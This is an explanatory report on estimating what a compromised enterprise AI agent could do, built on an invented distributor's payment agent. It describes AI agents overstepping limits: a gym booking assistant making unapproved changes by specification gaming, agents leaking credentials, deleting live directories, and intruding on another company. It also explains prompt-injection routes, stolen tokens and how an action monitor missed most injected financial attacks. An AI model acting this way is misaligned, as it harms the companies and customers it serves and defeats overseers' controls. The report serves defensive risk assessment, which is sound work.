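# Assessing what a compromised AI agent could do inside a company's systems

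## What a compromised enterprise agent is

An enterprise AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials. It chooses and carries out actions over several steps on a company's behalf. With the right credentials, for example, an agent can pay an invoice as well as answer questions about it, as a chatbot might. Companies now connect agents to their payment, customer and logistics systems, so anyone who gains control of an agent gains some of that access. A *compromised agent* is one whose actions an attacker chooses or steers, by any means. To work out what a compromised agent could do, a company needs to know how the agent is built, how much control the attacker has, and what the agent has permission to do.

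### The parts of an agent

An enterprise agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The model cannot pay an invoice or open a database by itself, so an ordinary program called the runtime feeds it text, reads its output and carries out the actions that the output requests. The runtime first gives the model the company's standing instructions, which set out the agent's job and rules. It then adds the task and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, such as looking up an order or sending an email. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes many of these tools as wrappers around existing software interfaces, with a description added so that a model can find and use them.

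The parts work together in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The model produces a request to search the order system, the runtime runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next request from the longer text. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Memory holds earlier conversation, intermediate results and notes between steps, and sometimes between tasks. Many of the problems with agents start because the company's instructions, the customer's question, the search results and the old notes all reach the model as one run of text.

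Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify the agent to other systems. They need not appear in the model's input, since the runtime or the tool can attach them to each request. Some agents have a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, and its permissions have to cover every task that anyone may give the agent. Other agents act on behalf of a particular employee and use that employee's permissions. South calls this delegation if the agent presents a token that names both the employee who granted the authority and the agent using it, and impersonation if the agent appears as the employee. After impersonation, someone investigating a strange payment cannot tell from the log whether the employee or the agent made it.

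Impersonation is common. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report in NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that people routinely give agents their personal and company logins. They also describe agents that run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. Such an agent can do everything the employee can do there, whether or not the task requires it.

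### An invented example: the distributor's agent

A hypothetical wholesale distributor uses an agent to deal with suppliers and customers. The agent reads email from outside the company. It can also send email, read 400,000 customer records, and change delivery addresses and suppliers' bank details. It releases up to 50 payments a day to suppliers, each usually $4,000 and at most $20,000. It does this without anyone's approval and without a check against purchase orders, which record what the company agreed to buy. The agent does all of this under one service account.

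Each of these permissions has an innocent reason. Suppliers do change banks, customers do move, and a clerk who approves dozens of ordinary payments a day may seem to add little. But together the permissions go well beyond what security agencies recommend. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the distributor's case, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. NIST finds that companies in early real deployments also put features and immediate value ahead of security, so the invented distributor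 is not much of an exaggeration.

### Four degrees of control

The word "compromised" covers situations that differ greatly in what the attacker can do, so it helps to sort them by the control the attacker has gained.

At the lowest degree of compromise, the attacker influences what the agent reads. Anyone who can email the distributor can do this. The attacker cannot yet choose the agent's actions, but can supply false information, for example by sending a message in a supplier's name that announces a new bank account. The agent may then cause harm by following the company's own instructions, much as a human clerk might. If the agent ignores the message, the attacker can still reach the agent but has achieved nothing else.

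An attacker gains more control by steering the agent's tool calls, including which tool it uses, on which record, and with what amount. The attacker can then use the agent's permissions, but only through the agent. This limits the attacker to the tools on the agent's list and to the time the agent is running. The model may also refuse the attacker's instructions or carry them out incorrectly. Limits in the tools still apply, so a payment tool that rejects amounts above $20,000 will also reject them when the attacker is steering the agent.

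An attacker who holds the agent's credentials can act without it, from another computer and at any hour. The company's instructions to the model and any filters on its output no longer matter, because neither the model nor the runtime is involved. The only remaining limits are those that the payment system, the customer database and the mail server enforce for that account. The attacker can end up with more access than the agent had, because a tool may offer a single operation while the key behind it opens the whole interface. NIST warns that static keys for software interfaces typically give such broad access. The distributor's limit of 50 payments a day still holds if the payment system itself counts the payments, but a thief with the key can bypass it if it is enforced only in the payment tool's code.

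The highest degree of compromise is control of the machine the agent runs on. The attacker can then rewrite the agent's instructions, tools and memory, and read its credentials as they arrive. Replacing a stolen token no longer helps, because the new one goes to the same machine. Any logs stored there become unreliable as evidence. The attacker may also be able to get other programs' secrets. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

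An attacker can enter at any of these points. Someone who buys a stolen token, for example, may never have sent the agent an email. An attacker can also gain more control after entering. Dehghantanha classes this privilege escalation as an "enabler", a step that increases the attacker's leverage before the harm begins, and gives the example of going from text input to running code on the host machine. An assessment that considers only the attacker's initial control will therefore underestimate what the attacker could do wherever the agent's own tools allow escalation.

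### Routes in

In a *prompt injection*, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

A *tampered tool* is a component the agent relies on that an attacker has altered or taken over. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain enough authority to modify contracts and approve payments.

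Anyone who has a *stolen token* can use it, unless the receiving system also requires proof that the user is the token's rightful holder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute such thefts to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect badly.

An *insider* already has legitimate access to the agent or its configuration. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

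An attacker's route into an agent does not by itself determine how much control they gain. A tampered tool might return misleading text to the model, copy the credentials that pass through it, or run code on the agent's machine, and these lead to quite different amounts of damage. An insider might have anything from a chat window to the administrator's password. The control gained is therefore the better starting point for estimating the damage, and the route matters mainly for judging how likely an attacker is to gain that control.

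### Privilege, least privilege and ambient authority

A privilege is a right to perform a kind of action on a kind of object, such as changing a supplier's bank details. Under the *privilege* entry in NIST's glossary of security terms, an authority sets down each privilege in policy or rules, so a company can in principle list every privilege its agent holds. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the privileges its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry covers both users and the processes that act on their behalf, and an agent can fairly be described as such a process.

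Least privilege is easy to state but hard to apply to agents. An engineer who sets up a payroll program knows what it will do, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable when it is deployed. The easy option is to grant too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar assistant that has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Similarly, the distributor's agent can read 400,000 customer records, though it needs only one to answer a question about a late parcel.

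The distributor would be exposed even if it applied the rule strictly. An agent that pays suppliers needs the privilege to do so, and an attacker who steers the agent can use that privilege too. The next thing to examine is how the payment system authorises each request.

Most systems decide whether to allow a request by checking who sent it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through, and people never have to indicate which right they are using. When the distributor's agent asks the supplier database to change an account number, the database checks whether the agent's service account may change account numbers and, since it may, makes the change.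 The request doesn't show whether the idea came from the finance manager or from a stranger's email.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this weakness long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

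Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its home directory, SYSX. To make that possible, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

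Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and a list of forbidden files would need revising with every new one. The code for the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence for an unrelated purpose.

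Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer who ran it and its own licence, and it could not keep the two apart. The customer only named the billing file, and the permission to write to it came from the compiler's licence. Tymshare first added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give the compiler one.

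The distributor's agent has the same problem as the compiler, but takes directions from more sources. It acts with the authority of the company's service account, and follows directions from the company's instructions, from employees and from any text its tools return. If a stranger's email leads it to redirect a supplier's payments, it does so with the company's permission, using a name and an account number that the stranger supplied.

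### Why a language model is harder to repair

Hardy's remedy relies on ordinary programs having separate code for separate tasks. The compiler has one piece of code that writes statistics and another that writes debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right authority. A language model has no separate parts like these, which is the main reason David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

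David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command to the database engine separately from the user's data, so the engine never treats the data as a command. Prompts have no equivalent separation. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the company's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious messages. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but doubts that they can ever rule one out.

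He argues from the way current models work that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. That tentative claim is enough for an assessment of possible damage, because a model that refuses hostile instructions nearly every time makes a loss less likely but doesn't reduce how large it could be. Capabilities would not fully solve the problem either. They would stop a stranger from naming a file or an account that the agent can't access, but if the agent holds several capabilities, the model still chooses among them, and the stranger's text can influence that choice.

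David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use the agent's tools, and to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The distributor does neither, and its agent reads email from strangers with the same account it uses to pay suppliers.

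## How attack analysis differs from malfunction analysis

David C's advice to assume the worst case differs from how engineers usually study failure. They list a machine's possible faults, estimate how often each one happens, and work first on those that are both common and harmful. This method suits a packaging line and much of what an AI agent does, but it works badly once an attacker is choosing the agent's actions. Running an ordinary fault analysis on the invented distributor's agent, and then adding an attacker, shows where the method fails.

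### Scoring faults one at a time

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a common method of this kind. ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from a professional society for quality management, traces the method to the US military of the 1940s. A team from several departments decides which process to study and where it begins and ends. The team describes the function of each part of the process with a verb and a noun, such as "pay invoice". For each function, it lists the failure modes, or ways the function could go wrong, and the consequences of each. It rates the severity of each consequence from 1 to 10, keeps only the highest rating for each failure mode, and then looks for root causes.

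The team also rates occurrence, which is how often the failure happens, and detection, which is how likely people are to notice it before it does harm. The detection scale is reversed, so a 10 means almost nobody would notice. Multiplying the three ratings gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first and scores the process again after each repair. In ASQ's example, a manufacturer with a tablet-packaging process treated numbers below 125 as acceptable.

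One failure mode for the distributor is that the agent pays the same invoice twice. Suppose the agent mistakes a supplier's reminder, with the invoice attached, for a new bill, and that this happens once in 2,500 payments, or once every 50 working days at 50 payments a day. Dale Anderson (2001), an engineer at Louisiana Tech University, sets out rating scales that can turn these assumptions into scores. A loss of $4,000 that the supplier will probably refund fits his description of a moderate effect with minor damage to property, which rates 5. One occurrence in 2,500 rates 4. Nobody compares payments with purchase orders, so the distributor learns of the mistake only when the supplier's next statement arrives. A detection rating of 7, for a slight chance of noticing, seems fair.

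| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier invoices | Agent pays one invoice twice | $4,000 missing until the supplier refunds it | Agent takes a reminder for a new invoice | 5 | 4 | 7 | 140 |

At 140, the duplicate payment would be over the tablet packager's threshold. A check that rejects any invoice number the company has already paid might improve the detection score to 2 and lower the product of the scores to 40. People who know the payment process could give the distributor this useful advice in an afternoon.

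The number deserves less trust than the advice. If the agent made the mistake five times as often, once in 500 payments, the occurrence rating would rise only from 4 to 5 and the product from 140 to 175. Anderson also prints a second occurrence scale, on which one in 2,500 falls between 5 and 6, so the product would be between 175 and 210 with no change in the agent. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a critique of the method's use in health care, explains that the ratings are ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad, and multiplying them has no mathematical justification. Rare disasters can therefore end up low on the list. If the distributor rated the deletion of its customer database 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, the product would be 36, about a quarter of the score for paying a bill twice.

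According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook stopped multiplying the ratings and instead uses tables that assign a priority to each combination. Hospitals still multiply them, as in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory. Better tables can fix the arithmetic, but the ratings still rest on assumptions that an attacker can break.

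### An opponent in place of chance

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet experts kept finding errors in well-known ones years after they were published. Anderson and Needham attribute this to the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare writing a protocol for such a network to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which they call Satan's computer. Most engineers work on Murphy's computer, where the machine is more or less good, the program is probably fairly bad, and things go wrong by accident.

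In one example, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money.

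In an FMEA, this would have appeared as a worn strip changing one customer's account number into another's. Wear might corrupt a number, but it would very rarely produce another customer's valid number, and the cardholder would then have to fail to notice whose money was coming out. A careful team would have had good reason to give the failure the lowest occurrence rating, and the bank's records would have supported that rating until the thief discovered the trick. He taught it to others, the fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal online.

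Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to attacks. Anderson and Needham mention a flaw in one published protocol that went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham helped write, that went unnoticed for seventeen. During those seventeen years, researchers found a different weakness in the second protocol but missed this one. The distributor can learn its rate of duplicate payments from its logs, but a year of logs without a theft is little help in predicting what happens after someone steals the agent's credentials.

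FMEA also treats failures as separate events. *The FMEA Process*, a manual from the software maker PTC, tells analysts to evaluate each potential failure mode independently. This is often a reasonable simplification for accidents. Suppose that on a given day the agent has one chance in 1,000 of entering the wrong bank details for a supplier, one in 1,000 of paying that supplier money it does not owe, and one in 1,000 of mishandling the supplier's questions about its account. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three happen on the same day is one in a billion. An attacker who controls the agent would cause all three deliberately, because together they amount to a theft. The FMEA would list the errors as three separate, unremarkable failures and would not include the theft.

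One in a billion is too low an estimate even for accidents, since an agent's errors are not fully independent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, notes that a hallucination, or invented fact, can become a wrong tool call and then influence later steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise describes the effects of autonomous decisions as compounding. An agent that has misread a supplier's name may well make several mistakes about that supplier. But nobody chooses those mistakes for profit, and most combinations of them would earn nobody any money.

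An attacker can also remove whatever normally corrects an error. When a satellite television customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message instructing the decoder to disable the customer's card. Anderson and Needham report that pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message. The distributor has a similar weakness. If the agent enters the wrong bank details by mistake, the supplier will eventually write to ask where its money is. But the agent reads the incoming email, so an attacker controlling it would see the complaint first and could send a reassuring reply.

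The detection rating has a related problem, because an attacker can avoid the signs that a malfunction leaves. A duplicate payment leaves two equal amounts and one invoice number in the accounts, where a clerk or a simple program can find them. An attacker can choose an ordinary amount and a likely-looking payee. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested one safety system that inspects an agent's actions before they take effect. It blocked all 176 harmful scenarios in a test of general criminal requests, but only 4 of 27 tasks in which injected text turned an agent against its user, and only 1 of the 10 that involved financial harm. The attacks it could not catch included payments of a plausible amount to a valid-looking recipient, which cannot be identified as wrong without information about whom the user had asked the agent to pay.

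The result comes from only a few tasks, and that system's rules caused part of the failure. Zhang and Jiang found that an ordinary language model, asked to classify the same actions, caught about 59% of the injection tasks. It still missed about four in ten, so a company has little basis for giving attacks the good detection ratings it might give clerical errors.

Most real attackers are less capable than the worst-case attacker. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management caused the great majority of security failures. Anyone estimating how often the distributor will be attacked should keep these opportunists in mind, but an estimate of the largest possible loss should assume a competent attacker, because one is enough to cause it.

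### Starting from the loss

A different family of methods starts with the outcomes a company cannot accept and works down towards their causes. The best known is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out in four steps.

The analyst first lists losses, meaning harm to anything that the people concerned value, and then hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The handbook gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where engineers cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a town but can control whether the plant releases any. For the distributor, one loss is losing money, and one hazard is paying an account to which it owes nothing. Whether it gets the money back depends on the banks and the recipient, which it cannot control. The analyst then restates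 each hazard as a constraint that the system must obey, in this case that the company pays only accounts to which it owes money.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure. Each controller sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback. The finance manager controls the agent through instructions, and the agent controls the payment system through its tools. The feedback the agent receives includes account balances, payment confirmations and suppliers' emails.

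Third, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems that contain language models, checks whether a command could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, continued too long or stopped too early. For the command to release a payment, this check identifies problems besides duplicate payments. The agent might fail to pay a supplier who then stops deliveries, pay the wrong account, or pay before the goods arrive. STPA calls these *unsafe control actions*.

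The analyst looks for causes only in the fourth step, and they need not include a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft descending to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer shuts off the thrusters while the spacecraft is still in the air. The command would have been correct if the feedback had been accurate. An FMEA that looked for broken components could easily miss this accident. The distributor's agent can make the same kind of error, since it acts on whatever the emails and search results lead it to treat as fact.

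STPA-Sec, the version for security, uses the same steps. *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes the change as a shift from unintentional to intentional disruptions. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysts build the control structure and find the unsafe control actions in the same way whether they are concerned with safety, security or privacy. The lander illustrates why, since a forged touchdown signal would produce the same command as a vibrating leg, and the same crash.

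Other work supports keeping effects and causes apart. *SAFE and Secure* presents a separate method that records an error's immediate effect on a component before considering its cause, so that one analysis can cover both faults and adversaries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The resulting list of hazards includes the tool emailing a report with unresolved validation errors, which is probably an accident, and a tampered description steering the analysis, which is an attack.

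STPA-Sec can miss an agent copying customer data, because its diagrams show commands and feedback, and copying a record need not involve any command that changes the process. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, collect criticisms that the method can overlook confidentiality and offers little guidance on deliberate causes. They propose mapping how data moves as well as who controls what, and in a trial on a Bluetooth car key, their version found more information-related problems than the original. The distributor could apply this idea simply by treating every read of a customer record and every email that leaves the company as a potentially unsafe action.

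### The same actions under two kinds of cause

A single list of unsafe actions that includes reading can serve both the malfunction and attack analyses of the distributor's agent. The distributor is invented, as are the malfunctions and attacks in this table.

| Action | Unsafe when | As a malfunction | As an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | The company does not owe the money | The agent takes a reminder for a new invoice and pays an honest supplier twice | The attacker has the agent pay false invoices, as often and for as much as the limits allow |
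| Change a supplier's bank details | The account is not the supplier's | The agent misreads a digit, and the bank probably rejects the next payment | The attacker supplies a working account shortly before a large payment is due |
| Read customer records | The task does not require them | A search is too broad, and one customer's address ends up in a reply to another | The attacker copies records in bulk and sends them out of the company |
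| Change a delivery address | The customer did not ask for it | The agent confuses two customers with similar names, and a parcel goes astray | The attacker picks valuable orders and has them sent to an accomplice |

The conditions in the middle column are the same for both analyses, and a rule that enforces them would help with both. The two columns to its right differ in timing and selection. The agent makes mistakes on whichever invoice or parcel it is handling, usually one at a time and with an honest person on the other side, while an attacker chooses the invoice, the day and the recipient. An attacker might also link actions from different rows, such as changing a supplier's bank details to collect the next payment, whereas a misread digit and a broad search are unrelated mistakes.

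Zhang and Jiang try to make this division formal. They define the owner as whoever deploys the agent, grants it access and answers for what it does. A series of actions causes *owner-harm* if it leaves the owner worse off, written U(s′) < U(s₀), and at least one of the actions helped to cause the change. Here U is the value the owner places on a state of affairs, s₀ is the state before the actions and s′ is the state after them. The harm is *direct* if the agent is its proximate cause, the nearest one in the chain of events. It is *indirect* if an adversary manipulated the agent into the harmful actions, as in a prompt injection.

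The definitions are useful because they treat the company that deploys the agent as the victim, which many safety tests do not. But some cases fit both definitions, and others fit neither. An agent that sends a payment because of an injected instruction is both the proximate cause of the loss and a victim of manipulation, so the harm is both direct and indirect. A thief who uses the agent's stolen credentials from another computer fits neither definition, because the agent does nothing. The before-and-after comparison is also flawed, because if a series of actions earns the company more than a thief takes during it, the formula shows no harm. It would be better to compare the result with what would have happened without the harmful action. For the distributor, the distinction between harm that an attacker caused and harm that no attacker caused is easier to apply.

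### Malfunctions in 2026

Public reports from 2026 give some idea of what agents do wrong without an attacker, and of what kept the damage down.

On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) linked the incident to *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The booking system's own rules evidently did not stop the assistant. The harm was small because only places in gym classes were at stake.

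Zhang and Jiang recount that in March a Meta agent posted to an internal forum without authorisation and exposed operational data. The incident was limited because the forum was internal and the company contained the exposure after two hours.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead gathered the variables stored on the computer, and leaked working passwords for production systems and tokens for HR systems. A leaked password is dangerous only until somebody replaces it, so quick replacement is the main limit on the harm from such a leak. The assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions, which suggests that no control stopped it early.

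Coding agents also published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The screenshots included billing records, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). The only obvious limit on the damage was that a picture of a billing system does not give anyone access to it.

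Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves commands that a user has approved, and some of those commands contain passwords or keys. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub repositories. No attacker caused the exposure, but anyone who found a working key could have used it to start an attack. A company that tracks malfunctions and attacks in separate departments might record such a leak as a minor fault and never check what the key gives access to.

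These cases don't show how often agents malfunction, because companies rarely announce small failures and nobody has counted the tasks that went well. They do show that luck in what the agent could access often limited the harm. The same behaviour in the distributor's payment system would have caused a more serious loss than a place in a gym class.

### Whether attack analysis covers malfunctions

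A company might reasonably wonder whether it needs to analyse malfunctions if an attacker can choose any action that a malfunction might produce. An agent's *reach* is every state of the company's systems that it could bring about while compromised, directly or through others. A malfunctioning agent uses the same tools and credentials, so whatever it does lies within that reach. The worst outcome an attacker could achieve is therefore at least as bad as any outcome of a malfunction.

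Unlike a malfunctioning agent, an attacker wants something. A thief who controls the distributor's agent would want payments and perhaps customer records, and would have little reason to scramble every delivery address, but a confused agent might scramble them. Zhang and Jiang describe coding agents that deleted directories in live systems after receiving broad access to files and an ambiguous instruction to clean up. An analyst who had asked only how a criminal could make money might not have considered deletion.

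The objection applies to an analysis that begins with motives, but not to one that begins with the agent's privileges and covers everything they permit, whether or not anyone would profit. The second kind is also more useful in practice, because some attackers destroy data to extort a payment, a rival or an angry former employee may want only disruption, and an attacker who is trying to steal can break things through clumsiness. So the distributor should list the scrambling of its delivery addresses among the reachable outcomes, even if it thinks a thief is unlikely to do it.

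Even then, the attack analysis covers only the size of the harm. It cannot show that duplicate payments will cost the distributor $4,000 every ten weeks, which may be more than it loses to crime in most years. The analysis may also miss faults that several agents share. If the distributor ran ten agents on one model, a faulty update could affect all ten on the same morning, but an assessment of a single compromised agent would count the damage from only one. People outside the company can also be harmed without the company losing anything, as the other gym customer was.

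Controls designed to stop an attacker are more likely to limit malfunctions than the reverse. A check for repeated invoice numbers prevents most duplicate payments, but an attacker can get past it by using a new number. A daily limit enforced by the payment system itself restrains both an attacker and a malfunctioning agent. If the distributor can afford only one analysis of the largest possible loss, it should do the one that assumes an attacker, and use FMEA for the routine errors it wants to make less frequent.

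A malfunctioning agent can have an aim if it is capable and pursuing the wrong goal. It may try several routes until one works, take steps in a useful order, and avoid actions that would get it stopped. This complicates the contrast between chance and an opponent, which assumes that malfunctions have no aim. In July 2026, an autonomous OpenAI system accidentally intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) argues from the incident that traditional security controls are not enough for such software.

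FMEA can score an agent of this kind, but the score has little evidence behind it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has learned to appear to share its developers' aims. The row lists a catastrophic severity, an occurrence that is low but above zero, and almost no chance of detection, because the deception is by definition not obvious. Together these ratings give an extreme score. But the occurrence rating is not based on any record of past failures, and a clean record would prove little because detection is so unlikely. An attacker causes the same difficulties. STPA works better here because it does not need frequencies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems.

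To estimate the damage, then, the distributor can treat a capable agent with a wrong goal as an attacker who already holds the agent's privileges, though the two would tend to act differently. A thief needs an account to receive the money and usually wants to leave with it. The agent needs no such account, and its wrong goal will probably come from its task, as the gym assistant's did. If the distributor told its agent to keep the number of overdue invoices at zero, the agent might start paying every bill on arrival without checking whether the goods had arrived. Most of those payments wouldn't benefit a thief, and the agent would have no reason to stop at an amount that looked normal.

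## Mapping everything a controlled agent can reach

The damage an agent could do depends on what it can reach, whether a thief controls it or it is a capable agent with a wrong goal. To find out what it can reach, an assessor can start with David C's rule, which is to assume that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly. The assessor then has to work out what a hostile person could do with those tools, but doesn't have to predict which emails would mislead the agent.

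Applying the rule means considering combinations of actions as well as individual tools, because an attacker could, for example, change a supplier's bank details to collect the next payment. The worst case should also include how other software, the warehouse and the staff respond to what the agent does.

### From a rule to a procedure

The assessor first lists the agent's tools, the credential behind each tool, and the rights that credential carries in the system that accepts it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds file permissions, network routes, tokens that other programs have delegated, and services that will act on the agent's behalf. It warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt will miss authority that comes from the agent's environment. Suppose the distributor had also given the agent's mailbox as the contact address for its account with a freight carrier. The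 carrier would not appear in a list of the agent's tools, but anyone who could read the mailbox might be able to take over that account.

The assessor then strikes out every limit that exists only in the prompt. If the distributor has told its agent never to pay a supplier within a week of a change of bank details, paying that supplier the same afternoon stays on the list of possible actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) likewise distinguishes an approval step written as an instruction, which a model can ignore, from one enforced by a separate program that every request must pass through. The assessor can keep limits that a tool or a receiving system enforces, and notes where the enforcement happens.

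For each direct action on the resulting list, the assessor writes down what it changes and what the attacker could do afterwards that was impossible before. The assessor adds those new actions to the list and examines them in the same way, until a full pass adds nothing. Checking each action on its own is not enough. In Muruaga's example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send outside email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

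### The calculation

Network security has long had a method for the repeated step. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) describes a network as a set of facts that are either true or false, such as "the attacker can run commands on this machine". Each exploit has preconditions, which must all be true before it works, and postconditions, which it makes true. One exploit in the paper copies files onto a victim's machine. Its preconditions are the copying program, the ability to run commands on a first machine, a network connection from there to the victim's machine, and a setting that makes the victim's machine trust the first. The copied files may then satisfy a precondition of the next exploit.

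The same method works for an agent if ordinary permitted actions take the place of exploits. Let F₀ be the facts that are true when the attacker gains control, including the agent's privileges. For each action a, let pre(a) be its preconditions and post(a) its results. Each round then computes

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ ⋃ { post(a) : pre(a) ⊆ Fₙ }

In each round, the assessor finds every action whose preconditions already hold and adds its results to the set of facts. The assessor stops when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because the list of possible facts is finite. The final set describes what the agent can reach. On a graph, the facts are points, and arrows run from each action's preconditions to its results. An attacker can follow an action's arrows only when all of its preconditions hold.

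The method assumes that no action takes away the attacker's ability to perform another. Ammann and colleagues call this monotonicity and acknowledge that some attacks violate it. One of their exploits uses up a network port that a second exploit also needs, though an attacker can often switch the port back and forth. They do not model an attacker who gets caught. The distributor's agent also violates the assumption, because each payment uses up part of the day's allowance of 50. As a result, the calculation may overstate what an attacker could do by including combinations of outcomes that are impossible in one day, but it will not omit an outcome for this reason. The number of payments possible in a day affects the size of the loss, which needs a separate estimate.

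### Permission and authority

The later rounds contain things the agent has no right to do itself. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use *permission* for what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and *authority* for all the effects it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. If Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't, Bob still has authority to read it as long as Alice sends him copies.

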